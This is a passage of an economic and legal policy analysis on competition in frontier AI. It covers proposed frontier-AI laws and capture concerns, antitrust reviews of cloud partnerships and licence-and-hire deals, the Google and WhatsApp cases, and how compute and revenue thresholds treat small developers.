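The draft is better evidence of attempted regulatory capture than anything publicly known about the August framework, but it has little to do with raising rivals' costs. A high bar for government intervention would benefit Anthropic and any smaller developer that the law covered.

### Amodei's November plan and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block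 training or releases. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He says Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks made the same charge in October 2025, when he blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause.

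Sacks is right that audits and resident evaluators are largely fixed costs, which are harder for a small firm to bear. Whether small firms would have to pay them depends on how the law is written. Amodei describes his plan as frontier legislation, and a law with a high threshold would exempt most customised models, but a badly drafted one might not. The law would have to specify, for example, whether a business that modifies a frontier model or the original developer is responsible for testing the result.

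The cost of the audits could keep newcomers out, but the speed limit would mainly hold back the leaders. Suppose that a new model lets a lab do research 1.5 times as fast. In 90 days with the model, the lab would do 135 days' worth of research. If it had to wait to use the model, it would do only 90 days' worth and lose 45 days of progress, while a developer without such a model would lose nothing.

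Some critics focus on Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A columnist in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* thinks stricter rules would probably entrench the company. Anthropic might like a slower race if everybody slowed equally, because it could keep its lead for less money. If the rules slowed only the most advanced labs, the labs behind Anthropic would narrow the gap. Whatever Amodei's motives, the effect on competition depends on which labs have to comply.

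Product liability would also affect large and small firms differently. A large lab can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up. But a start-up with few assets can't pay for a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit may give it less reason to be careful.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a test of how buyers react to a demanding new law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic, before and after enforcement began in May 2018.

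One week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 per cent for users in the EU. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among the vendors, measured by a form of the HHI, rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

A large vendor can lose business and still gain market share if its rivals lose proportionally more. In a hypothetical market, one vendor has 50 contracts and ten small ones have 5 each, so the HHI is 50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750. If the large vendor loses 3 contracts and the small ones lose 12 between them, the total number of contracts falls by 15 per cent. The large vendor's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent (47 of 85 contracts), and the HHI rises by 18 per cent to about 3,260.

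The overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Other research suggests a lasting effect on new products. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones.

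The GDPR is a useful guide to what a broad mandatory AI law might do, but a poor guide to the present review. It applied to small firms from the start, while the August framework exempts most of them. Websites could also be liable for how a vendor handled their visitors' data, so they had a legal reason to drop risky vendors. Companies that buy an unreviewed AI model face no penalty under the June order. In both cases, though, cautious buyers may turn to familiar names without any regulator asking them to. The GDPR study also gives a reason to wait before judging the review, since a measurement taken after one week would have missed the later recovery.

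### Do large drug companies get faster approval?

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a drug was effective, in addition to proof that it was safe. L. G. Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that research productivity then fell severely at smaller firms. The largest firms suffered only a moderate decline and gained more from weaker competition than they lost from that decline, much as Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts.

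Mary Olson found in 1997 that FDA review times varied with the characteristics of the company as well as those of the drug. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed why faster approval for established companies may not mean that they had captured the agency.

Carpenter modelled a regulator that has no wish to help the industry. As evidence about a product arrives, the regulator can approve it or wait for more. Waiting brings political pressure from people who want the product, but approving a bad one damages the regulator's reputation. Even this regulator's decisions can favour established firms. For example, patients who have no treatment press hard for the first drug that might help them, so the first company may get a quicker decision than later ones.

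A regulator's familiarity with a firm can have a similar effect. Suppose a regulator requires the equivalent of 20 pieces of good evidence before approving anything, and can gather two a month. It knows nothing about a newcomer, so the review takes 10 months. An established firm's record is worth 8 pieces of evidence, so its review takes 6 months. The regulator applies the same standard to both, but the established firm gets to market four months sooner.

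Carpenter had found evidence of the political pressure in an earlier study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs sooner when the disease they treated had a wealthy patient organisation or received more media coverage. The study shows that a regulator can respond to outside pressure without taking orders from the companies it regulates, though it does not rule out capture.

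The advantage of familiarity probably carries over to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with government testers since 2024, so the testers know both companies' models and staff. A newcomer might need a longer review even if nobody meant to treat it unfairly. The advantage of arriving first is less likely to carry over, because the first AI model with a dangerous ability would attract more suspicion than the tenth. Thomas's findings are relevant mainly to proposals for mandatory approval, because a drug company needs FDA approval to sell a drug, while an AI developer can skip voluntary review and still sell its product.

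### What data would settle the matter?

The simplest useful record would list every request for review, with the developer's name, the dates, the outcome and any refusal. Researchers could then see whether small developers wait longer for comparable models. Carpenter's work is a reason to interpret a longer wait cautiously, since it might only mean that the testers knew less about those developers.

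To measure buyers' preferences, researchers would need spending data from before and after customers learned that a model had passed review. They could compare the change in spending among cautious buyers, such as banks, with the change among other companies. If the reviewed labs' share of spending rose from 85 to 93 per cent among banks and from 85 to 88 per cent among other companies, the estimated effect of review would be 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed for banks alone.

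Researchers would learn much less by comparing whole models instead of customers, because the government has reviewed so few models that only a very large effect would show up. If sales growth typically varied by 50 percentage points from one model to another, a comparison of ten reviewed models with ten unreviewed ones would have a standard error of about 22 points. The true effect would have to be around 63 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

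To tell whether the labs had shaped the rules, researchers would need successive drafts of the framework and the benchmark, and the labs' comments on each draft. Waiting times and sales figures could not show this. If officials repeatedly adopted changes that eased the leading labs' burdens but made entry harder, without a good security reason, that would be strong evidence of capture.

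## What have competition authorities done?

Competition authorities have examined many of the largest deals in frontier AI since 2023 and blocked none of them. Their orders have changed the conduct of two companies, Google and Meta. Both disputes were about how chatbots reach users, through phones and browsers in Google's case and a messaging app in Meta's, and not about who finances a lab or hires its staff.

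### The American study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The concern was that a company that sells compute, owns part of one lab and builds its own models may have reasons to treat other labs badly.

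Much of the money went back to the investors as payment for cloud services. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, the latter more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. Such commitments make the investments safer than they look. If, hypothetically, 40% of cloud revenue were profit, Anthropic's $4 billion commitment would earn Amazon $1.6 billion even if Amazon's stake became worthless. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner defaulted.

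Exclusivity varied from deal to deal. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. At least one other, less well-known term required a lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a better model on its own service first. Labs also had technical ties to their partners. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving 17 months later.

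According to the documents, at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One had permission to distill its partner's models, and planned to train its own models on their outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Smaller developers do not get these advantages, and in 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

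These documents are good evidence of what the contracts allowed but weak evidence of harm. The staff heard only from the five companies, not from their rivals, and said that their report was neither a legal nor an economic analysis. When the FTC released the report, then-chair Lina Khan nevertheless warned that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Andrew Ferguson, who replaced Khan three days after the vote to publish, partly dissented. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed the technology's promise for growth and productivity.

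The study led to no remedy. The FTC could have gone further, since under American law a stake can be unlawful even if the investor does not control the company. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against DuPont's 23 per cent holding in General Motors because it gave DuPont an advantage in selling paint and fabrics to the carmaker. A case against a cloud company could follow the same reasoning, but it would need proof that rival suppliers or rival labs had been harmed. That is harder to show now that OpenAI and Anthropic each buy compute from several companies.

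### Why the British reviews ended without action

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships, and Microsoft's with Mistral, under merger law. It can examine a deal only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation", which has three parts:

1. Two businesses must cease to be distinct, because one has gained some degree of control over the other.
2. The deal must be large enough. At the time of the Anthropic reviews, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together needed at least 25 per cent of the supply of some product or service in the UK.
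3. If the deal is already complete, the CMA must refer it for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion or of the key facts becoming known, whichever is later.

Only then does the CMA ask whether the deal harms competition.

British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without such an interest. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect that policy, for example through a veto, a board seat or the supply of something essential to the company. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had long tested the limits of material influence in cases about minority shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships let it consider contracts as a source of influence too.

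| Partnership | Control | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | No material influence | Not decisive | Did not qualify, May 2024 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Left undecided | Both tests failed | Did not qualify, September 2024 |
| Google–Anthropic | No material influence | Turnover too low; share of supply left undecided | Did not qualify, November 2024 |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Not reached | Did not qualify, March 2025 |

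The CMA decided the two Anthropic cases on different parts of the test. Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to be told of a possible takeover in time to make a counteroffer. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA did not have to decide whether these rights amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's British sales were too small. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA considered Google's non-voting shares, loans, compute and consultation rights together and found no material influence. Some of those rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

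Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the closest case. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him four days later with Microsoft's support. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. If so, Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and makers of office software. OpenAI was also a large customer for compute, so an exclusive contract with Microsoft could leave rival cloud providers with less business.

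The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) weighs three sources of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board. It had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's staff did as much as Microsoft to reverse it. Microsoft had more leverage through compute, because for years OpenAI could buy it from nobody else. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy, since OpenAI had found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

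In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal over most new compute. This helped settle the case. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to make the change, but OpenAI's need for more compute is enough to explain it. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics suspected political pressure on the CMA, arguing that the government's demand for a focus on growth may have guided the result. The government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive that January. However, the CMA's published reasoning is consistent with the legal test, and the critics' evidence is mainly the timing.

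The CMA never assessed whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI raised competition concerns, and it said explicitly that its decision was not a finding that there were none. It could no longer review the most important step, Microsoft's acquisition of material influence in 2019. At that time OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the CMA saw no reason to investigate, and by the time OpenAI was important, the deadline had passed. A large company could therefore acquire considerable influence over a future leader in AI without any British authority ever assessing the effects.

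Parliament has since narrowed the gap in the size test. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review deals in which one company has at least 33 per cent of the supply of some product and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided that the other has a link to the UK. A large cloud company's deal with an AI lab might meet this test even if the lab's UK sales were tiny. The CMA would still have to find that the company had some level of control over the lab, and act in time.

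### How licence-and-hire deals avoid notification

American merger law requires companies to notify the authorities of large acquisitions of shares, assets or controlling interests. Hiring another company's employees does not count as such an acquisition. An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one usually does not, because the seller can still license the technology to others. A buyer that hires a start-up's best people, pays for a non-exclusive licence and leaves the company in place may therefore not have to notify the deal, even if the start-up can no longer compete.

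In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two co-founders, in a deal that set the pattern for later deals. It paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, and Inflection used the money to pay its investors. Amazon hired Adept's founders and about two-thirds of its staff that June. Google's deal with Character.AI in August cost $2.7 billion, and Character.AI's former chief executive became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

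The CMA treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* reports its reasoning that developers are the core of any company that builds models, so hiring them can count as a merger "even without further assets". This is probably the most important legal finding on such deals so far, because it is based on what the buyer gained instead of how the lawyers described the deal. But the CMA allowed the deal because, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition between the two businesses. CRA's *CMA clear Microsoft’s hiring of former Inflection employees after phase 1 review*, by economists who advised Microsoft, gives two reasons: many companies were developing models, and Inflection was not an important competitor.

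Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal, although none could review it under its own law. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept such requests. The countries withdrew them and the Commission dropped the matter. It has since encouraged national authorities to refer similar deals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), but under the ruling they can do so only if they have the power to review the deal themselves.

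Nvidia's agreement with Groq, which designs chips for running models, is the largest test in the United States. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the $17 billion deal this way to avoid antitrust review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia already dominates AI chips, and the deal may remove a rival that could have forced it to cut prices.

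A case against Nvidia's Groq deal would be hard to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that Groq still exists and that the licence did not transfer control of it, so officials would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. The notification law does let them disregard a structure that companies adopted to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. The evidence they need is probably in Nvidia's internal documents, which might show, for example, that lawyers advised changing a planned purchase into a licence.

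As of September 2026 the inquiry was still open. The department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. If the offence were a failure to notify, the fine would hardly deter anyone. At the maximum set in 2025, $53,088 a day, a full year's violation would cost

$53,088 × 365 = $19.4 million,

or about 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid. The real deterrent would be a ruling that such deals count as acquisitions, since future buyers would then have to file and wait.

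FTC Chair Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine these deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review (Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026)). Another commissioner, Mark Meador, quoted by WilmerHale, raised the separate concern that a company may hire experts mainly to keep them from rivals. In March the agency's top antitrust official said that some of the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026)).

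The agencies have not issued a new rule. In February 2026 a federal court struck down the longer notification form that they had introduced a year earlier. On March 25 they asked for public comments on a replacement, including on licence-and-hire deals, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The comment period closed on May 26. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, warns that a rule covering non-exclusive licences could apply to a large number of ordinary transactions. For example, a software company might have to notify the agencies if it licensed a patent and later hired two of the inventors.

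In June, Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding licence-and-hire deals before they close. Early detection matters because an authority can ask a court to stop a planned deal, but can't easily return engineers to a start-up they left a year ago. No American authority is publicly known to have taken such a deal between AI companies to court.

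### Google's search monopoly and Gemini

The American case with the clearest effect on AI was originally about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. By the time he considered remedies, chatbots were answering questions that people used to type into Google. The Justice Department feared that Google would use similar contracts to put its chatbot, Gemini, on phones.

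Mehta's decision of September 2025 therefore covers generative AI. Google may not make exclusive contracts for Search, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. For example, it can't require a phone company to install Gemini to get access to its app store. It can still pay for placement, but in December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year so that rivals can bid again each year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use Search. AI companies can qualify, and their chatbots could use the data to look up current facts.

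The judge rejected the department's more drastic requests, including a forced sale of Chrome and a ban on payments. He cited the rise of AI companies as a reason for caution, saying they had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way that no search engine had for years. The department had proposed in 2024 that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but it had already dropped that proposal in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm the company.

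Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February. Google asked to postpone the data-sharing during the appeal, but not the limits on its contracts. Those limits are a real change in conduct, but their effect on competition between chatbots may be modest because a phone company that is free to install ChatGPT may still prefer Gemini if Google pays more.

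### WhatsApp, publishers and cloud services in Europe

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms on which businesses can connect software to WhatsApp. The new terms barred companies whose main product is an AI assistant, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. The ban took effect for existing providers in January 2026. Meta argued that chatbots strained a system built for customer service and that users could reach them in other ways.

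The theory of harm is that Meta was using its strength in messaging to win a market where it was behind. Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers. The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that an authority can make before proving its case. The Commission rarely uses this power, but it thought that rivals could suffer serious and irreparable harm if it waited.

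In March Meta offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. Whether this solved the problem depends on the price. At an assumed 5 cents a message, a user who received ten replies a day would cost a rival

€0.05 × 10 × 30 = €15 a month.

A company could pass the fee on to paying subscribers, but most people use chatbots for free, so a high enough fee would work much like a ban.

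Another Commission case, opened on December 9, 2025, concerns Google's use of other people's content. Google shows AI-written summaries, based partly on publishers' pages, above its search results. A publisher that refuses may lose its place in those results, so the Commission suspects that Google can take the content on terms no publisher would accept from a smaller company. The case also covers YouTube, where creators must let Google use their videos, including for training its models, while YouTube's rules stop rival developers from doing the same. If the Commission proved this, the practices would harm publishers, who lose visitors, and competing labs, which have to pay for data or go without. Opening the case was not a finding against Google, and such investigations have no legal deadline.

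The EU's cloud inquiries are more preventive. In November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can still designate a service as a gateway that businesses depend on to reach customers. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the law suits cloud computing, since the law was written with consumer platforms in mind. The worry is that customers can't easily move their data and software to another provider. That would leave a smaller developer with fewer suppliers of compute and less room to bargain.

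The Commission aimed to finish the first two investigations within 12 months. Even if it designated the services in November 2026, the companies would not have to comply for another six months.

### Lawsuits between AI companies

Companies can also bring antitrust cases themselves. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They claimed that Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's software and had favoured it in the App Store. They argued that more users bring a chatbot more feedback and revenue, so rivals would fall behind for reasons other than quality. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims, but that autumn the judge refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Gemini models for its assistant, Siri, which makes it harder to argue that the OpenAI deal had closed the iPhone to other labs.

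Musk had less success with an earlier claim in California that OpenAI had created an illegal boycott by asking investors in its October 2024 funding round not to fund competing labs. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue a preliminary injunction because there was too little evidence that investors had agreed to this. xAI had also raised billions of dollars by then, which weakened the argument that it was short of investors. Private suits can reveal documents that authorities have not seen, but they also let a company use the courts to slow down a rival.

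### Should authorities wait?

The main argument for restraint is that the market is young. Prices are falling, new models keep arriving and the leader has changed within two years. Ferguson told MLex that "the LLM market is so competitive right now" and that companies are more likely to buy technology to use it than to keep it off the market. *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), by the judge and legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, makes the general argument. It says that if a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, high profits will attract competitors who eventually correct the mistake, whereas a mistaken ban on a useful practice stays in place and its lost benefits go unseen.

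Those who want early action reply that digital markets have not corrected themselves in time. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 and lost in 2025. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, long after its search engine had become dominant, and the remedy came five years later. Similarly, by the time Microsoft's original investment in OpenAI had become important, the CMA could no longer review it.

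Both sides are weighing the same two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a market will tip unless an authority acts, *L* the loss if it tips and *C* the cost of intervening when there was no need. Acting early is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If the loss from tipping is ten times the cost of a needless intervention, an authority should act once the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the two are equal, it should wait until tipping is more likely than not. (This assumes that the intervention would work.)

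The evidence of price-cutting and new entry is a good reason to avoid drastic measures, but not modest, reversible ones. Breaking up a partnership could cut off a lab's compute, and a mistake would be hard to repair. An order that keeps WhatsApp open for a year does Meta little harm if the Commission is wrong, and requiring companies to report licence-and-hire deals adds some paperwork and a wait.

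### How many actions changed a firm's conduct?

The table counts the official actions described above, excluding private lawsuits. It counts the three EU cloud investigations as one action and shows the European cases as of spring 2026.

| Action | Number | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of cloud partnerships | 1 | No |
| CMA reviews of cloud partnerships | 4 | None by order; Microsoft loosened its terms with OpenAI during one |
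| CMA review of Microsoft–Inflection | 1 | No, allowed |
| European Commission on Microsoft–Inflection | 1 | No, dropped |
| Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia–Groq | 1 | Not by September 2026 |
| FTC examination of licence-and-hire deals | 1 | No new rule known |
| US remedy against Google | 1 | Yes, limits on contracts for Gemini and other products |
| Italian order on WhatsApp | 1 | Yes, Meta exempted Italian numbers |
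| European Commission case on WhatsApp | 1 | Yes, Meta offered access for a fee |
| European Commission case on publishers' content | 1 | No |
| EU cloud investigations | 1 | No |

Three of the 14 actions changed what a company did, or four if the CMA deserves credit for the new terms between Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the three concerned the same WhatsApp policy. None of the eight other actions on partnerships and hiring produced an order. Only the CMA, in the Inflection case, examined the competitive effects of such a deal, and it found no reason to stop it.

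## Which policies could help smaller developers?

Most proposals to help smaller developers would make it cheaper for them to compete a few months behind the frontier. Few would help them reach the frontier, because that takes billions of dollars' worth of compute a year. Publishing the review rules would cost the government almost nothing, while a single one-gigawatt data centre would cost $38 billion.

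### Changing the review process

The easiest measure is to publish the August framework without the classified benchmark and threshold. Every developer could then prepare for a review as early as the companies at the August briefing can.

An open application route would let any developer ask for a test and get an answer by a set date. The June order lets a developer ask only whether its model qualifies. A June 2026 draft bill, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

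The best evidence for open applications comes from finance. Since 2016, start-ups have been able to apply to the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where they try out products under supervision. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital in the two years after they entered. The regulator picked promising applicants, which may explain some of the difference, although the researchers also compared early entrants with firms that entered later. If AI investors react the same way, a government test would be worth more to an unknown developer than to Anthropic.

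Testers' time is the main cost of a review. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per expert, a review that takes ten people 30 days costs about $290,000. Twenty extra reviews a year would cost $5.8 million, more than half of CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

A fixed deadline would stop a small firm's application from waiting indefinitely behind those of larger firms. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that developers may release a model once the deadline passes, and Khan points out that this makes the review only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. A deadline for starting a review would carry less of this risk than one for finishing it.

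Shared test suites save each developer from building its own. The UK's AI Security Institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But developers can train on public test questions, and the gap between scores on public and private questions in Amazon's comparison suggests that some do. A government could therefore publish the software and a few sample questions and keep the other questions private.

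The government could help small developers with security costs by giving them grants or by providing a secure facility where they could place their models for the review. Similarly, the FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application but can waive the fee for a small company's first one. The objection is that taxpayers would pay part of a private firm's costs, though the sums are small.

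A clear path for open-weight models would have to specify who submits a model before release and what happens if it fails. For modified models, the European Commission's guidelines offer a workable rule that makes a company responsible as the provider if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The rule would spare most companies that customise someone else's model, but it could miss a modification that uses little compute to remove the safeguards.

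### How thresholds spare small firms

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases a developer's duties on its training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must publish and follow a detailed safety framework. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Developers below the compute threshold have none of these duties.

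Ziosi (2026) notes in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act and a Michigan bill, based mostly on CSIS's analysis.

| Rules | Compute test | Money test for the main duties | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | Optional |
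| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year | Optional |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Similar scope | Similar scope | Required |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the main ones | None | Required by the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (not passed) | None | Over $5 million of compute for the model and $100 million for all models in 12 months | Required |

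Mistral's Large 4 probably falls between the European and American compute lines. If its 4,000 chips were equivalent to 12,000 H100s and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed for two months, training took about

12,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than twice the EU's upper threshold but a quarter of California's. Mistral could therefore face the heaviest European duties for this model and none under SB 53. An exception in the EU code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators, which should help small firms.

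Supporters of exempting small firms argue that most of them pose little risk and would struggle to cover fixed costs. Opponents respond that a firm's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.

Compute thresholds also become less protective over time. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outscored it with a sixth of the compute, equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. Exempt firms could develop a dangerous capability in a year that only covered labs have now.

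The EU lets its AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. A weaker provision in a draft of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if small developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but the attorney general could not have covered them without a new law. The legislature dropped this provision. CSIS suggests that Michigan replace its low spending test with a power to designate models.

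A cheap screening test may be better than either a full exemption or full coverage for small developers. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of them would each pay $1 million a year to comply with the main duties, and that this would cut the risk of a $1 billion disaster by a tenth. The $20 million is worth spending only if the chance of such a disaster without the duties is at least 20 per cent a year. If a screening test costing each developer $50,000 caught the same dangerous models, the total cost would fall to $1 million and the break-even chance to 1 per cent. Only developers whose models failed the test would then take on the full duties. This estimate leaves out those developers' later costs, and a screening test could miss some dangerous models.

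### The proposals before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July 2026; Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it | Independent assessment, no binding federal safety standards |
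| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026 | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; sponsors released an outline on November 19, 2026 | Government evaluators inside labs, federal safety standards |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats company size in the most detail. It starts with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold as California, then sorts developers by their finances over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

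Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. Only very large developers would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough. A start-up would have 90 days from when it first counted as large to publish its framework.

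This burdens small firms less than a single cut-off would. A developer that spent $300 million a year would stay below the large tier, whatever it earned. The weakness is that a developer enters that tier only if it meets both financial tests. Safe Superintelligence is worth $32 billion, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but it has never sold a product. A company like that could train a frontier model, spend several billion dollars and still have only the lightest duties. The bill's June predecessor had the same gap because it used only a $500 million revenue test, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

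The July text also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the rules. But the regulator would need the power to lower the compute threshold to address the danger Newsom described, because efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Congress would have to pass a new law before the regulator could cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

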